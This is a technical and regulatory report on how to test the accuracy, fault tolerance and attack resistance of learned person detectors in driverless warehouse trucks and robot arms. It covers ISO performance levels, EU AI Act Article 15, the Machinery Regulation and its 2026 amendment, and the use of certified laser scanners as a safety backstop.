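# Testing accuracy, fault tolerance and adversarial robustness of AI perception and navigation in industrial robots

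## What industrial robots perceive and how their safety is rated

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move, carry or work on goods in factories and warehouses. Fences kept early robots away from people. Robots that share the floor with workers instead need sensors, and software that uses the sensor signals to decide whether to drive on or stop. Learned components, such as neural networks that detect people, make up a growing share of that software. Their behaviour comes from training on data, whereas older software follows rules that an engineer wrote. European law requires such systems to be accurate, fault-tolerant and resistant to attack, but sets no numerical thresholds for these properties. Machine builders already rate the reliability of safety equipment on a numerical scale, but the scale is older than the learned components, and much of the argument about how to test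 them is over whether it suits them.

### Two machines

A driverless industrial truck carries pallets or shelves through a warehouse. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard ISO 3691-4, covers both automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. It defines a truck's path as the area swept by the truck, its load and any trailers. If a person steps into that path from behind a tall rack in a warehouse aisle, the truck must stop.

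A robot arm in a shared workspace stays in one place but moves quickly, within reach of a worker who hands it parts. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, a 2026 paper, describes one way to protect the worker without a fence. Software estimates the worker's posture from camera images and predicts, for each tracked point on the body, a set of positions that should contain it over the next short interval. A movement counts as safe if the space the arm is about to sweep does not touch any of these sets. The method's safety therefore depends on how often a hand or an elbow turns up outside its predicted set.

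### From sensor to brake

A common layout on the truck has two signal paths to the brakes. One starts at a safety laser scanner near the floor, which sends out light pulses in a flat fan and calculates distances from how long the reflections take to return. The scanner, which is type-tested and certified for this job, compares the distances with a protective field, an area around the truck whose size usually depends on speed. Any object inside the field triggers a stop, so the scanner does not need to distinguish a leg from a pallet, and it does not do so. ISO 3691-4 uses the term "virtual bumper" for contactless equipment of this sort, as opposed to a pressure-sensitive bumper, which reacts only on contact.

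The other track handles ordinary driving. A detector marks the people, pallets and forklifts in camera images. Localisation software estimates the truck's position and heading from laser measurements, wheel rotations and a stored map. Path-planning software uses that estimate, the map and the detected objects to compute a route and a speed, which the drive controller turns into commands to the motors and brakes.

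Learned components are most firmly established in detection. A typical recent paper, *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025), runs three methods on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Two use geometry. One detects an obstacle when it breaks a projected laser stripe, and the other calculates the obstacle's height from the shift of the stripe in the camera image, with a typical error of 17.8 millimetres. The third, a learned object detector, achieved a perfect score on a standard measure that combines objects found with false alarms and accepts a detection when the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough. That score describes performance on one collection of images and does not measure failures per hour of driving. Localisation and path planning can run on geometry and search algorithms alone, although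 developers can use learned components there too.

How much a learned component matters for safety depends on which track it is in. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies uses of AI by this criterion. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, describes the scheme in the 2025 German edition of its handbook on machine controls. Level A1 applies where the AI is part of the safety-related system and decides automatically, as when the camera detector itself triggers the emergency braking. Level C applies where the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, as when a camera detector slows the truck early so that the scanner has to stop it less often. Level D applies where the AI is separated from the safety function well enough to rule out any influence on it.

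### Four reasons for a missed person

Quite different faults can lead a detector to output "no person" while somebody is standing in the aisle. The output looks the same each time, but the kind of test that could have caught the error depends on its cause.

An ordinary error occurs when the camera works and the light is normal, but the network still fails on the kind of input it was trained for, perhaps a man crouching half behind a pallet. Every learned detector makes such errors at some rate, and the obvious way to find that rate is to count them.

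A fault is a break or change in the machine, such as a cracked lens, dirt on the scanner window, a loose cable or a corrupted computation. A computation can go wrong without lasting damage when a single bit flips in a memory cell or processor, which engineers call a soft error. The draft revision of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) covers soft errors in a separate part of an annex, with a worked example of how much they add to the hourly failure rate. A neural network with one altered value may keep producing output that looks normal.

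Perception can also fail because conditions change. The equipment is sound and nobody interferes, but the surroundings have moved outside the range for which the developers trained and tested the system. DGUV gives the example of a camera-based person detector in an unlit room, which will predict with high confidence that nobody is there. The confidence value gives no warning because the network has no separate way to detect that the picture is black. An ordinary brightness sensor would detect this, and DGUV suggests using one as a cross-check. Where the overall uncertainty is high, DGUV advises handing the decision to a conventional system, or going into a safe state and asking a human.

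An attack differs from all of these because it is intentional. A person might print a pattern that makes the network overlook whoever wears it, or shine a light into a sensor. Average error rates are of little use against attacks because an attacker searches for an input that causes a failure rather than choosing one at random.

The boundaries are not perfectly clear. Dust on the window of one scanner is a fault, while dusty air in a sawmill is an operating condition that the manufacturer should have stated. DGUV makes a related distinction between reliability, the ability to maintain performance under specified conditions, and robustness, which extends to faults and to conditions far from those of training. A truck can therefore be reliable without being robust, and a test report that gives one accuracy figure for "the detector" usually covers only reliability.

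### Safety functions and performance levels

Machine safety engineers rate individual safety functions rather than the robot as a whole. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, an earlier English edition of the handbook, defines a safety function as one that reduces the risk from a particular hazard to an acceptable level. The function covers the whole chain from sensor to logic to actuator, so a poor brake makes it a poor safety function even if the scanner is excellent.

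The designer has to specify the safety function before building it. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the specification must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted time between the two, and how often the situation arises. For the truck, the trigger is a person in the path, the reaction is braking to a standstill, and the permitted time follows from speed and distance.

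ISO 13849-1 then rates how dependably the control system performs the function, on a scale of performance levels (PL) from a to e (the most demanding). The required level depends on whether an injury could be serious (permanent or fatal), whether people are exposed often (more than once every 15 minutes) or for long periods, and whether they have a realistic chance of getting out of the way. If the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent or long, the function needs PL d when avoidance is possible and PL e when it is hardly possible.

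Designers of driverless trucks can often skip these questions, because ISO 3691-4 contains a table of required levels. According to *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition lists 27 safety functions. Detecting people and controlling the braking system both require PL d, while controlling the parking brake requires only PL b.

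Each performance level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to do its job; nobody has to be hurt. Levels a and b cover everything from 10⁻⁴ down to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The three stricter bands, as DGUV gives them, are these (the last column converts them into years of continuous operation):

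| Performance level | PFH, dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure on average every |
|---|---|---|
| c | from 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Even if each truck has a dangerous failure only about once a century, failures can be frequent across a large fleet. A fleet of 1,000 trucks at the upper edge of PL d would have one about every 1,000 hours, or every six weeks.

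Engineers calculate a PFH rather than measure it from observed failures. The calculation uses the system's architecture, the failure rates of its parts, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects itself (its diagnostic coverage), and the risk that one cause disables several parts at once. In the simplest design, a single channel without self-diagnosis, the PFH is the reciprocal of the mean time to a dangerous failure. The standard's simplified method caps that time at 100 years, or 876,000 hours, for such a channel. The lowest PFH this method can give the channel is therefore 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c, just short of PL d.

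To improve on this, the designer has to add self-tests or a second channel. Self-tests that catch 90 per cent of dangerous failures in time would ideally leave a tenth of them, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The real rate is higher, because test equipment also fails and overheating can disable several parts at once. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 13849-3, 2026) gives formulas for one and two channels, with and without diagnostics. The designer then adds up the PFH values of the sensor, logic and brakes, so all three share one limit.

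### Why a missed person is not a worn-out relay

These calculations start from random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out or a transistor breaking down. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but records of many identical parts yield a failure rate. DGUV distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which originate in the specification, design or software and which only a modification can remove. In addition to the PFH, ISO 13849-1 requires measures against systematic failures, such as reviews, tests and disciplined software development. But as DGUV notes, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. That edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), also draws most of its examples from stationary machines, and according to its introduction, the drafters did not consider whether mobile machinery has requirements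 of its own.

PFH was devised for hardware failures, and a misrecognition is a different kind of problem. A network with fixed weights does not wear out, and whether it misses a person depends on what is in front of the camera. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) concludes that hardware techniques do not apply to machine learning models, partly because such models behave non-deterministically. That reason is weak for a person detector, which normally gives the same output for the same image. The paper's stronger reason is that hardware techniques are used to find defects in single components, while harm from a learned system often emerges from the behaviour of the whole system.

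*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes the opposite approach and treats the input images as random draws. It analyses an emergency braking system that relies on a learned sign detector. Each missed detection has a constant probability, so it enters the calculation in the same way as a random part failure. This works if the images drawn resemble those the system will encounter in service. In the paper's model, the worst case is a detector that fails on every image in a sequence, so checking another image from that sequence does not help.

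*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* calculates a PFH for the robot arm. It multiplies the probability that a body point leaves its predicted set by the probability that such a failure leads to a contact the system had judged safe. It estimates the second factor by replaying the failed predictions at random positions around the robot. The paper notes that a bounded PFH is necessary but not sufficient for a performance level, and that its pipeline has only a single channel, so it cannot on its own meet an architecture category that requires tolerance of a single fault.

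### The warehouse truck in numbers

Suppose the truck encounters a person in its path ten times an hour and its stopping function must reach PL d. The miss probability is the chance that the detector fails to trigger a stop in time during one encounter.

The truck can stop in time only if the person appears beyond its stopping distance. Suppose it drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to trigger the brakes, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It rolls 0.45 metres before the brakes act and another 1.13 metres while braking, about 1.6 metres in total. It will hit a person who steps out one metre ahead, however good its detector is. The example therefore covers only people who appear far enough away for the truck to stop.

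Even so, it lies at the edge of what the truck standard covers. TÜV Rheinland reports that the 2020 edition requires a stop before contact with a stationary person, and lists people who step sideways into the path as out of scope. That exclusion no longer appears in the scope clause of the 2023 edition. Where a product standard leaves a hazard out, the manufacturer has to assess it separately, and that assessment might require a stricter level than PL d. Ten encounters an hour count as frequent exposure. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, avoidance can be classed as hardly possible on the sole ground that the hazard arises too fast. Together, these ratings point to PL e, which makes PL d the lenient choice for this truck.

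PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At ten encounters an hour, the next person arrives on average six minutes after the scanner fails silently, so a dangerous hardware failure soon becomes a missed stop. It is therefore reasonable to hold a learned detector to the same hourly limit, although ISO 13849-1 does not prescribe this conversion. The match is rough because a failed scanner misses everybody until someone takes the truck out of service, while a detector may miss one person and stop for the next. Dividing the hourly limit by ten encounters gives a maximum miss probability of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million encounters, assuming perfect hardware. If the controller and brakes already account for 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the detector may miss no more than six people in a hundred million.

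## What European law requires, and from when

The limit of one miss in ten million encounters is calculated from an ISO standard. The two European laws that matter most for the truck set no such figure. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and its Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers machines of all kinds, including driverless trucks, and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Until July 2026, a robot with a learned component in a safety function was due to fall under both laws. An amendment then ended the direct application of Article 15 to machinery and required the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect Article 15, so its wording still matters to anyone planning tests for a robot.

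### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A manufacturer can only show that a system achieves a level by measuring it. The measurements have to be repeated to show consistency, since a warehouse will change its racks, lamps and work clothes several times during a truck's life. The paragraph does not specify the level or how far performance may decline over the years. A truck whose detector misses one person in 10,000 encounters would, at ten encounters an hour, fail to stop about once every 1,000 hours, and Article 15 sets no numerical limit that rules this out. The manufacturer must argue that a given level is appropriate, and can use PL d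 to support the argument.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It contains no requirement for the manufacturer to test against. The legislators evidently knew that the measurement methods were not ready.

Paragraph 3 most clearly implies a test, because the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics, and nobody can honestly declare an accuracy without measuring it. But it sets no minimum accuracy, metric or sample size. A provider could therefore declare the near-field obstacle detector's perfect score on one collection of images. A critic could object that this score is not the "relevant" metric. A warehouse operator surely needs the probability of a miss under the stated operating conditions and the number of encounters behind that figure,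 since a detector with no misses in 300 encounters and one with no misses in 30 million would both score 100 per cent.

Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. The obvious test is fault injection, in which an engineer might, for example, unplug the truck's camera, alter a value in the network's memory or send two contradictory position estimates, and record what the truck does. The paragraph does not specify what share of faults the truck must detect or how soon it must stop. Because "as possible" ties the requirement to what technology allows, the same truck might pass one year and fail a few years later.

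Under the same paragraph, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A truck with a certified scanner to back up its camera has this kind of redundancy, but a manufacturer who relies on the camera alone can still argue for resilience in some other way. Developers of systems that go on learning after sale must also keep biased outputs from distorting later operation. If a truck retrained itself on its own journeys and labelled every aisle in which it had not braked as empty, each person it missed would become a training example of an empty aisle. This rule does not affect a detector whose weights stay fixed.

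Paragraph 5 turns to attacks. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The paragraph lists weaknesses peculiar to AI:

- data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
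- flaws in the model

Measures against these attacks must cover prevention, detection and response "where appropriate". The truck would need an adversarial test, for example with printed patterns on a jacket. Article 15 does not specify how large the pattern may be, how much the attacker knows about the network, how many attempts are allowed, or how many successes are tolerable. A detector might resist every postcard-sized pattern but fail against a poster-sized one, and the article does not specify which size should decide the test result.

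### The Machinery Regulation's own requirements

Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines. Much of it is absolute, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of performance. Under section 1.2.1, faults in the control system's hardware or logic, and errors in that logic, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The system must withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, which is easy to test by covering the scanner's window and checking whether the truck stops.

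Read literally, these sentences require a dangerous failure rate of zero. No machine achieves that, and even PL d allows some dangerous failures. The annex's general principles partly resolve this conflict. They make the requirements mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the machine must come as close as possible. The manufacturer's risk assessment and standards determine how close is sufficient.

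Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The truck may therefore learn a quicker route to the loading dock, but not to drive with a protective field too short for its speed.

Stricter duties apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. They must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and this data must be kept for one year. The regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving", so it is uncertain whether these duties apply to a detector whose weights the manufacturer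 froze before delivery. For control systems generally, a separate log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software must be kept for five years. The sections on control systems, corruption and autonomous driving contain no other figures.

In section 1.1.9, "corruption" means unwanted changes to software, data or the hardware that gives access to them. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which compliance depends and protect them from accidental and intentional corruption. The weights of a person detector plausibly count as such data. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and connecting another device to it must not create a hazard. A tester could try to load altered weights, then check that the truck rejects them and has logged the attempt.

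A printed pattern on a jacket changes neither software nor data, so section 1.1.9 does not seem to cover it. The clause on malicious attempts in section 1.2.1 is a better basis, but it covers only reasonably foreseeable attempts, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether anyone in a warehouse would wear such a jacket. Article 15 is less open to interpretation because it names adversarial examples. It is also clearer about poisoned training data, which may do its damage long before the machine is built.

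Chapter 3 of the annex, on mobile machines, defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work within its area without an operator's permanent involvement. Section 3.3.3 gives two ways to protect people from it, and both may be needed, depending on the risk assessment. The machine must either drive in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices "intended to detect any human", domestic animal or other obstacle in its vicinity if a collision could cause harm.

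Of all the provisions, this one applies most directly to the man behind the rack. "Any human" includes somebody who is crouching or half hidden. But "intended to detect" describes the device's purpose without setting a success rate, and "vicinity" gives no distance. The truck's manufacturer therefore has to specify both the detection range and the probability of a miss.

The truck must also not create a hazard if it loses power or its network connection (section 1.2.6) or if its steering fails (3.3.5). Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to watch the truck remotely, and to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The truck must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive (3.2.4). A supervisor cannot replace the detector, because section 3.3 requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself even while it is receiving remote orders.

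### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. Hardly any of these requirements apply directly to products under Section B, so the product law itself has to incorporate them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

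Only a few of the AI Act's provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 15 is not one of them. Those that still apply include the classification rule in Article 6(1) and Articles 102 to 112, which are mostly amendments to other laws and final provisions. The new Article 60a also applies. It allows member states to let manufacturers test such systems in real conditions, provided the state adopts a framework with safeguards.

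In exchange, the amendment requires the Commission, under Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, to add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation's Annex III. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are legal acts it issues under powers from Parliament and Council. The new requirements must "reflect" the AI Act's technical requirements, including those in Article 15, and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

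Neither word obliges the Commission to copy the existing wording. It could carry over "appropriate level of accuracy" unchanged, which would give machine builders no more guidance than they have now, or it could write something specific to machines, such as a duty to declare misses per encounter. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety policy in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, and likewise expects the effect to depend on what the delegated acts contain.

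No draft appears to be public as of early December 2026. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, wrote in August that the Commission had launched a proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation, but they seem to be referring to the mandate in the amendment rather than to a draft. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another two. To meet the deadline, the Commission would have to notify them of the act by the start of June 2028, or by the start of April to allow for an extension. A manufacturer who learned the final requirements that late would have weeks to run tests that may need months of driving.

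### A truck sold in 2027

The requirements for the truck's learned detector therefore arrive in stages:

| Date | What applies to a newly sold truck |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The old Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation with Annex III as it stands, including sections 1.1.9, 1.2.1 and 3.3.3 |
| From 11 December 2027 | In addition, the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of products with digital elements |
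| By 2 August 2028 | In addition, requirements in Annex III that reflect Article 15 |

The manufacturer of a truck that goes on sale in March 2027 must show that faults do not lead to hazards, fit devices to detect people (unless the truck drives in an enclosed zone), protect the detector's weights and keep the required logs. No EU rule yet obliges the manufacturer to declare the detector's accuracy, and no requirement mentions adversarial examples by name. A buyer can ask for the purchase contract to cover both. The manufacturer may also choose to follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, where they exist, and gain a presumption of conformity for the AI-related requirements.

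According to ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, several industry associations asked the Commission's expert group on machinery for two postponements. One would have delayed independent assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the regulation had settled the topic. The other would have moved section 1.1.9 and the logging rule in section 1.2.1 to 11 December 2027, to coincide with the Cyber Resilience Act. ETUC opposed both. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record that the Commission foresaw no delay to the security provisions "at present", and that a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a plan B. The minutes also describe the guide as non-binding, so it can explain Annex III but cannot add an accuracy threshold to it.

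The dates do not seem to have changed. In November, Ciupek (2026) still wrote in *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet*, an article in the German engineering weekly *VDI nachrichten*, that from 2027 networked machines must be secure when they leave the factory. Ciupek also warns that AI brings new connections to the cloud, which turn old weaknesses in factory control networks into a risk.

The rules are less clear for a model that is already on sale in August 2028. The AI Act has a grace period that lets a manufacturer keep selling new units of an existing type as long as the design does not change significantly. The 2026 amendment added no such clause to the Machinery Regulation. The delegated acts will presumably determine whether a truck model launched in 2027 can still be sold unchanged in 2029.

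### What counts as a safety component

The new requirements will apply to AI that counts as high-risk because it is itself a machine or a "safety component" of one, and only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. They will therefore not cover every learned component in a robot.

Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2026 amendment kept both tests and added that fulfilling a safety function means being intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

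According to recital 7 of the amendment, the legislators thought the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves.) Under the recital, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and a system has no safety function if it is intended "solely" for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function either.

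A camera detector that triggers the truck's emergency braking is easy to classify, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. A detector that only slows the truck early and leaves the stop to the scanner is harder to classify. Its manufacturer might describe its purpose as smoother traffic, and that description would carry considerable weight under recital 7, but the consequence test does not depend on it. If the scanner reliably stops the truck whenever the camera fails, the camera's failure arguably endangers nobody, but on a truck without a scanner it plainly would endanger people. This reasoning is harder to apply to localisation software, which does not detect people.

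The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of "safety component", under which a component must meet four conditions. It must be intended for a safety function, its failure must endanger people, it must be on the market as a separate product, and the machine must be able to function without it or with a normal component in its place. A detector that the truck's manufacturer develops and sells only inside the truck does not meet this definition but can still meet the AI Act's. Because the new duty in Article 8 refers to the AI Act's classification, the Machinery Regulation will apparently use the term in two senses.

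### The dispute over the move

Ståhl and Romani, writing for ETUC, open with a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They object that the amendment replaced clear, directly applicable duties with rules that nobody has written yet. They argue that standards can fill the gap temporarily but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

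industriAll Europe, a federation that represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, had objected while the amendment was still under negotiation. It warned of dangerous loopholes and regarded a narrower definition of safety components as potential deregulation. It asked for a binding clause against any reduction in protection, for an assessment of the effect on worker safety, and for evidence that the existing arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers.

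The argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. Ståhl and Romani report that parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance in the name of European competitiveness. The official argument, in Recital 42 of the amendment, is that applying both laws to the same machine "might lead to overlaps", that machinery has a specific nature, and that a sectoral approach is simpler. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should in principle no longer face one conformity assessment for the AI component and a second for the complete machine.

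Some of the unions' complaints are overstated. Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They are right about data governance, bias and quality management, but Annex III does address malicious interference and learning phases. It also requires some machines to record their safety decisions, and such a record is close to the one missing from the forklift story. It would not help the driver much, because it serves only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks for it, and this provision gives workers' representatives no right to it.

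The same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for all AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the move did not cause the wait either. Had machinery stayed in Section A, Article 15 would have bound the truck from that same day. The move did change the consequence of a delay, because the requirements would have taken effect automatically in Section A, whereas in Section B they need an act that the Commission has yet to adopt. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the AI Act's standards, the original one in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

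The unions have a stronger case when they ask why the move was necessary. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to integrate its risk and quality management into existing procedures. For the laws that remain in Section A, the amendment also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where the product law protects people at least as well. This milder remedy could have dealt with overlaps in machinery too. Recital 42 cites the nature of the sector but gives no estimate of the cost of the overlap, so it does not provide the evidence industriAll Europe requested. However, the final text moved only machinery out of Section A, whereas the proposal the federation opposed would have removed twelve product laws. The requirement for a "consistent" level of protection also partly meets the federation's demand for a clause against regression, although a court would find it harder to apply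 than a plain ban on lowering the standard.

### Outside the European Union

Northern Ireland still follows EU rules for many goods after Brexit, and its Department for the Economy (2026) has summarised the machinery amendment's coming duties, including risk management, data governance and incident reporting. Great Britain's 2008 machinery regulations are based on the directive that the EU is about to repeal. That directive has no section on protection against corruption or on autonomous mobile machinery. In the United States, federal workplace law puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards, and robot safety standards are largely voluntary. An American warehouse operator may therefore have to ask for the detector's miss probability without any rule obliging the manufacturer to have measured it. European operators are in the same position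 until the delegated acts apply.

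## The case for leaving safety to conventional sensors

EU law does not specify how often the truck's learned detector may miss people, and some safety specialists would design the truck so that its safety does not depend on that rate. They would use learned components to steer, choose routes and recognise pallets, but rely on a certified sensor with simple logic, such as a scanner, to stop the truck. If the camera detector missed a man stepping out from behind a rack, the scanner would still stop the truck when his leg entered its protective field.

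If the separation is complete, the safety calculation depends only on the failure rates of the scanner, logic and brakes. It no longer includes the detector's miss probability, so the detector does not have to meet the limit of one miss in ten million encounters.

### A learned driver and a simple monitor

The scanner needs its own measurements and its own connection to the brakes, so that a malfunctioning navigation computer cannot override it. Its safety outputs carry a voltage only while the field is clear, so a cut cable stops the truck just as a person in the field would.

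The learned component must also be unable to shrink the field, whose length has to match the truck's speed. SICK's *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI‑pro* (2023), the operating instructions for a safety laser scanner, describes a conventional solution in which wheel sensors report the speed over two channels and the scanner switches between stored fields accordingly. If learned software chose the field, its errors would again affect the safety function. Choosing the field by map position would let localisation errors affect it too.

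In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues at the German occupational safety organisations KAN and BAuA compare two driverless trucks that learn better routes as they drive. On the first, protective sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions, and the researchers consider it compatible with the Machinery Directive. On the second, a machine learning method that nobody can interpret also adjusts the speed, and it keeps learning in service. The researchers concede that this truck does not necessarily create new hazards, but they reject it because no proven method can assess its risk.

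Even with complete separation, the learned component can affect safety indirectly. Another of their examples is a robot that learns to stack parts on a pallet while a separate safety function enforces limits on size and weight. The risk assessment assumes a maximum rate of demands on that function, and the learned strategy must not exceed it. Similarly, if the truck's route planner cuts close to rack ends, it causes more emergency stops, each of which relies on the scanner and brakes working.

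### Who argues for it and who practises it

The main argument, made by Mattiuzzo and colleagues, is that training data represent only a subset of all possible inputs, so nobody can reliably rule out a wrong decision at some point in the machine's life. Beckers (2025) adds in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, published in the journal *DGUV Forum*, that tiny changes in conditions can greatly affect an AI system's decision, even though the system is deterministic at its core. Beckers recommends using AI for now as an assistance function, which formally contributes nothing to the required risk reduction. A manufacturer can therefore only add it to safety functions that are already sufficient without it.

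Neither text treats the barrier as permanent. Mattiuzzo and colleagues list what would make their second truck acceptable: a recognised development method, a way to check the algorithm's reliability, the required performance level with the AI included, and a check after each learning step that the truck still respects its limits. They already accept one learned component in a safety role, a decision tree, which engineers can read and verify. It detects faulty sensors in a die-casting plant and triggers a stop. Their criterion is therefore whether proven methods can assess a component, which rules out most neural networks today but not all learned components.

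KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025), a joint position of German employers, employees, governments and accident insurers, is more permissive. It allows AI to perform safety functions if it can be shown that the AI's wrong decisions cannot make the whole system behave unsafely. A separate scanner is the obvious way to meet this condition, but the wording allows others.

Other sources follow the approach without arguing for it. ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on machine learning in machinery, excludes safety-related control parts that contain AI, as CEN (2022) and UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025) note. The exclusion shows only that the report does not deal with AI in safety functions, though it is sometimes taken as a verdict against it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot arms that slow down when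 a laser scanner detects somebody in a warning field and stop when the person enters the protective field inside it. The speed falls linearly as the person approaches, partly because a safety assessor can easily follow such a rule during acceptance testing. SICK sells the scanners, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

### How a laboratory tests a scanner

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61496 series sets out the tests for sensors that protect people at machines. Part 3 (IEC, 2025) covers devices that emit near-infrared light and locate objects by its reflection. It defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. For a planar scanner, the test piece is a cylinder whose diameter is the smallest object size the manufacturer promises the scanner will detect.

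The cylinder is designed to be hard to detect. Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from a maker of black coatings, lists the requirements of an earlier edition as a diameter of 30 to 200 millimetres, a length of at least 200 millimetres, and a surface that reflects only 1.6 to 2.0 per cent of the scanner's light. According to ASTM (2022), the US truck standard B56.5 similarly uses flat black test pieces to represent a standing leg and a torso lying on the floor, and a third piece for flat objects such as boxes and doors.

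Much of the confidence in scanners comes from testing them with a thin, nearly black cylinder at the edge of their range. Whether a scanner detects an object depends mainly on a few physical quantities, such as size, distance and reflectance, so a scanner that detects this cylinder should also detect a thicker, paler trouser leg closer by. Nobody has an equivalent worst-case object for a neural network, because its errors do not depend on a few physical quantities in this way. A network may, for example, recognise a dim figure and miss a well-lit one.

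The laboratory also checks detection under interference. The 2025 edition includes tests with incandescent lamps, reflective backgrounds, light that reaches the receiver by several paths, and a second device of the same design. Further tests introduce single electrical faults. SICK gives these values for the version of its scanner with a 5.5-metre range:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Rating | Type 3, PL d |
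| Dangerous failures per hour | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Object size detected at full range | 70 mm (a leg) |
| Darkest detectable surface | 1.8 per cent reflectance |
| Shortest response time | 70 milliseconds |
| Ambient light | up to 40,000 lux, or 3,000 from a source in the scan plane |
| Even dirt on the window | up to 30 per cent without loss of detection |

Heavier dirt makes the scanner switch off its safety outputs, which stops the truck. The scanner's failure rate is low enough for PL e, but the IEC 61496 series limits Type 3 devices like this one to PL d. For the hazard to the man behind the rack, a strict risk assessment can require PL e, and one such scanner would then not be enough.

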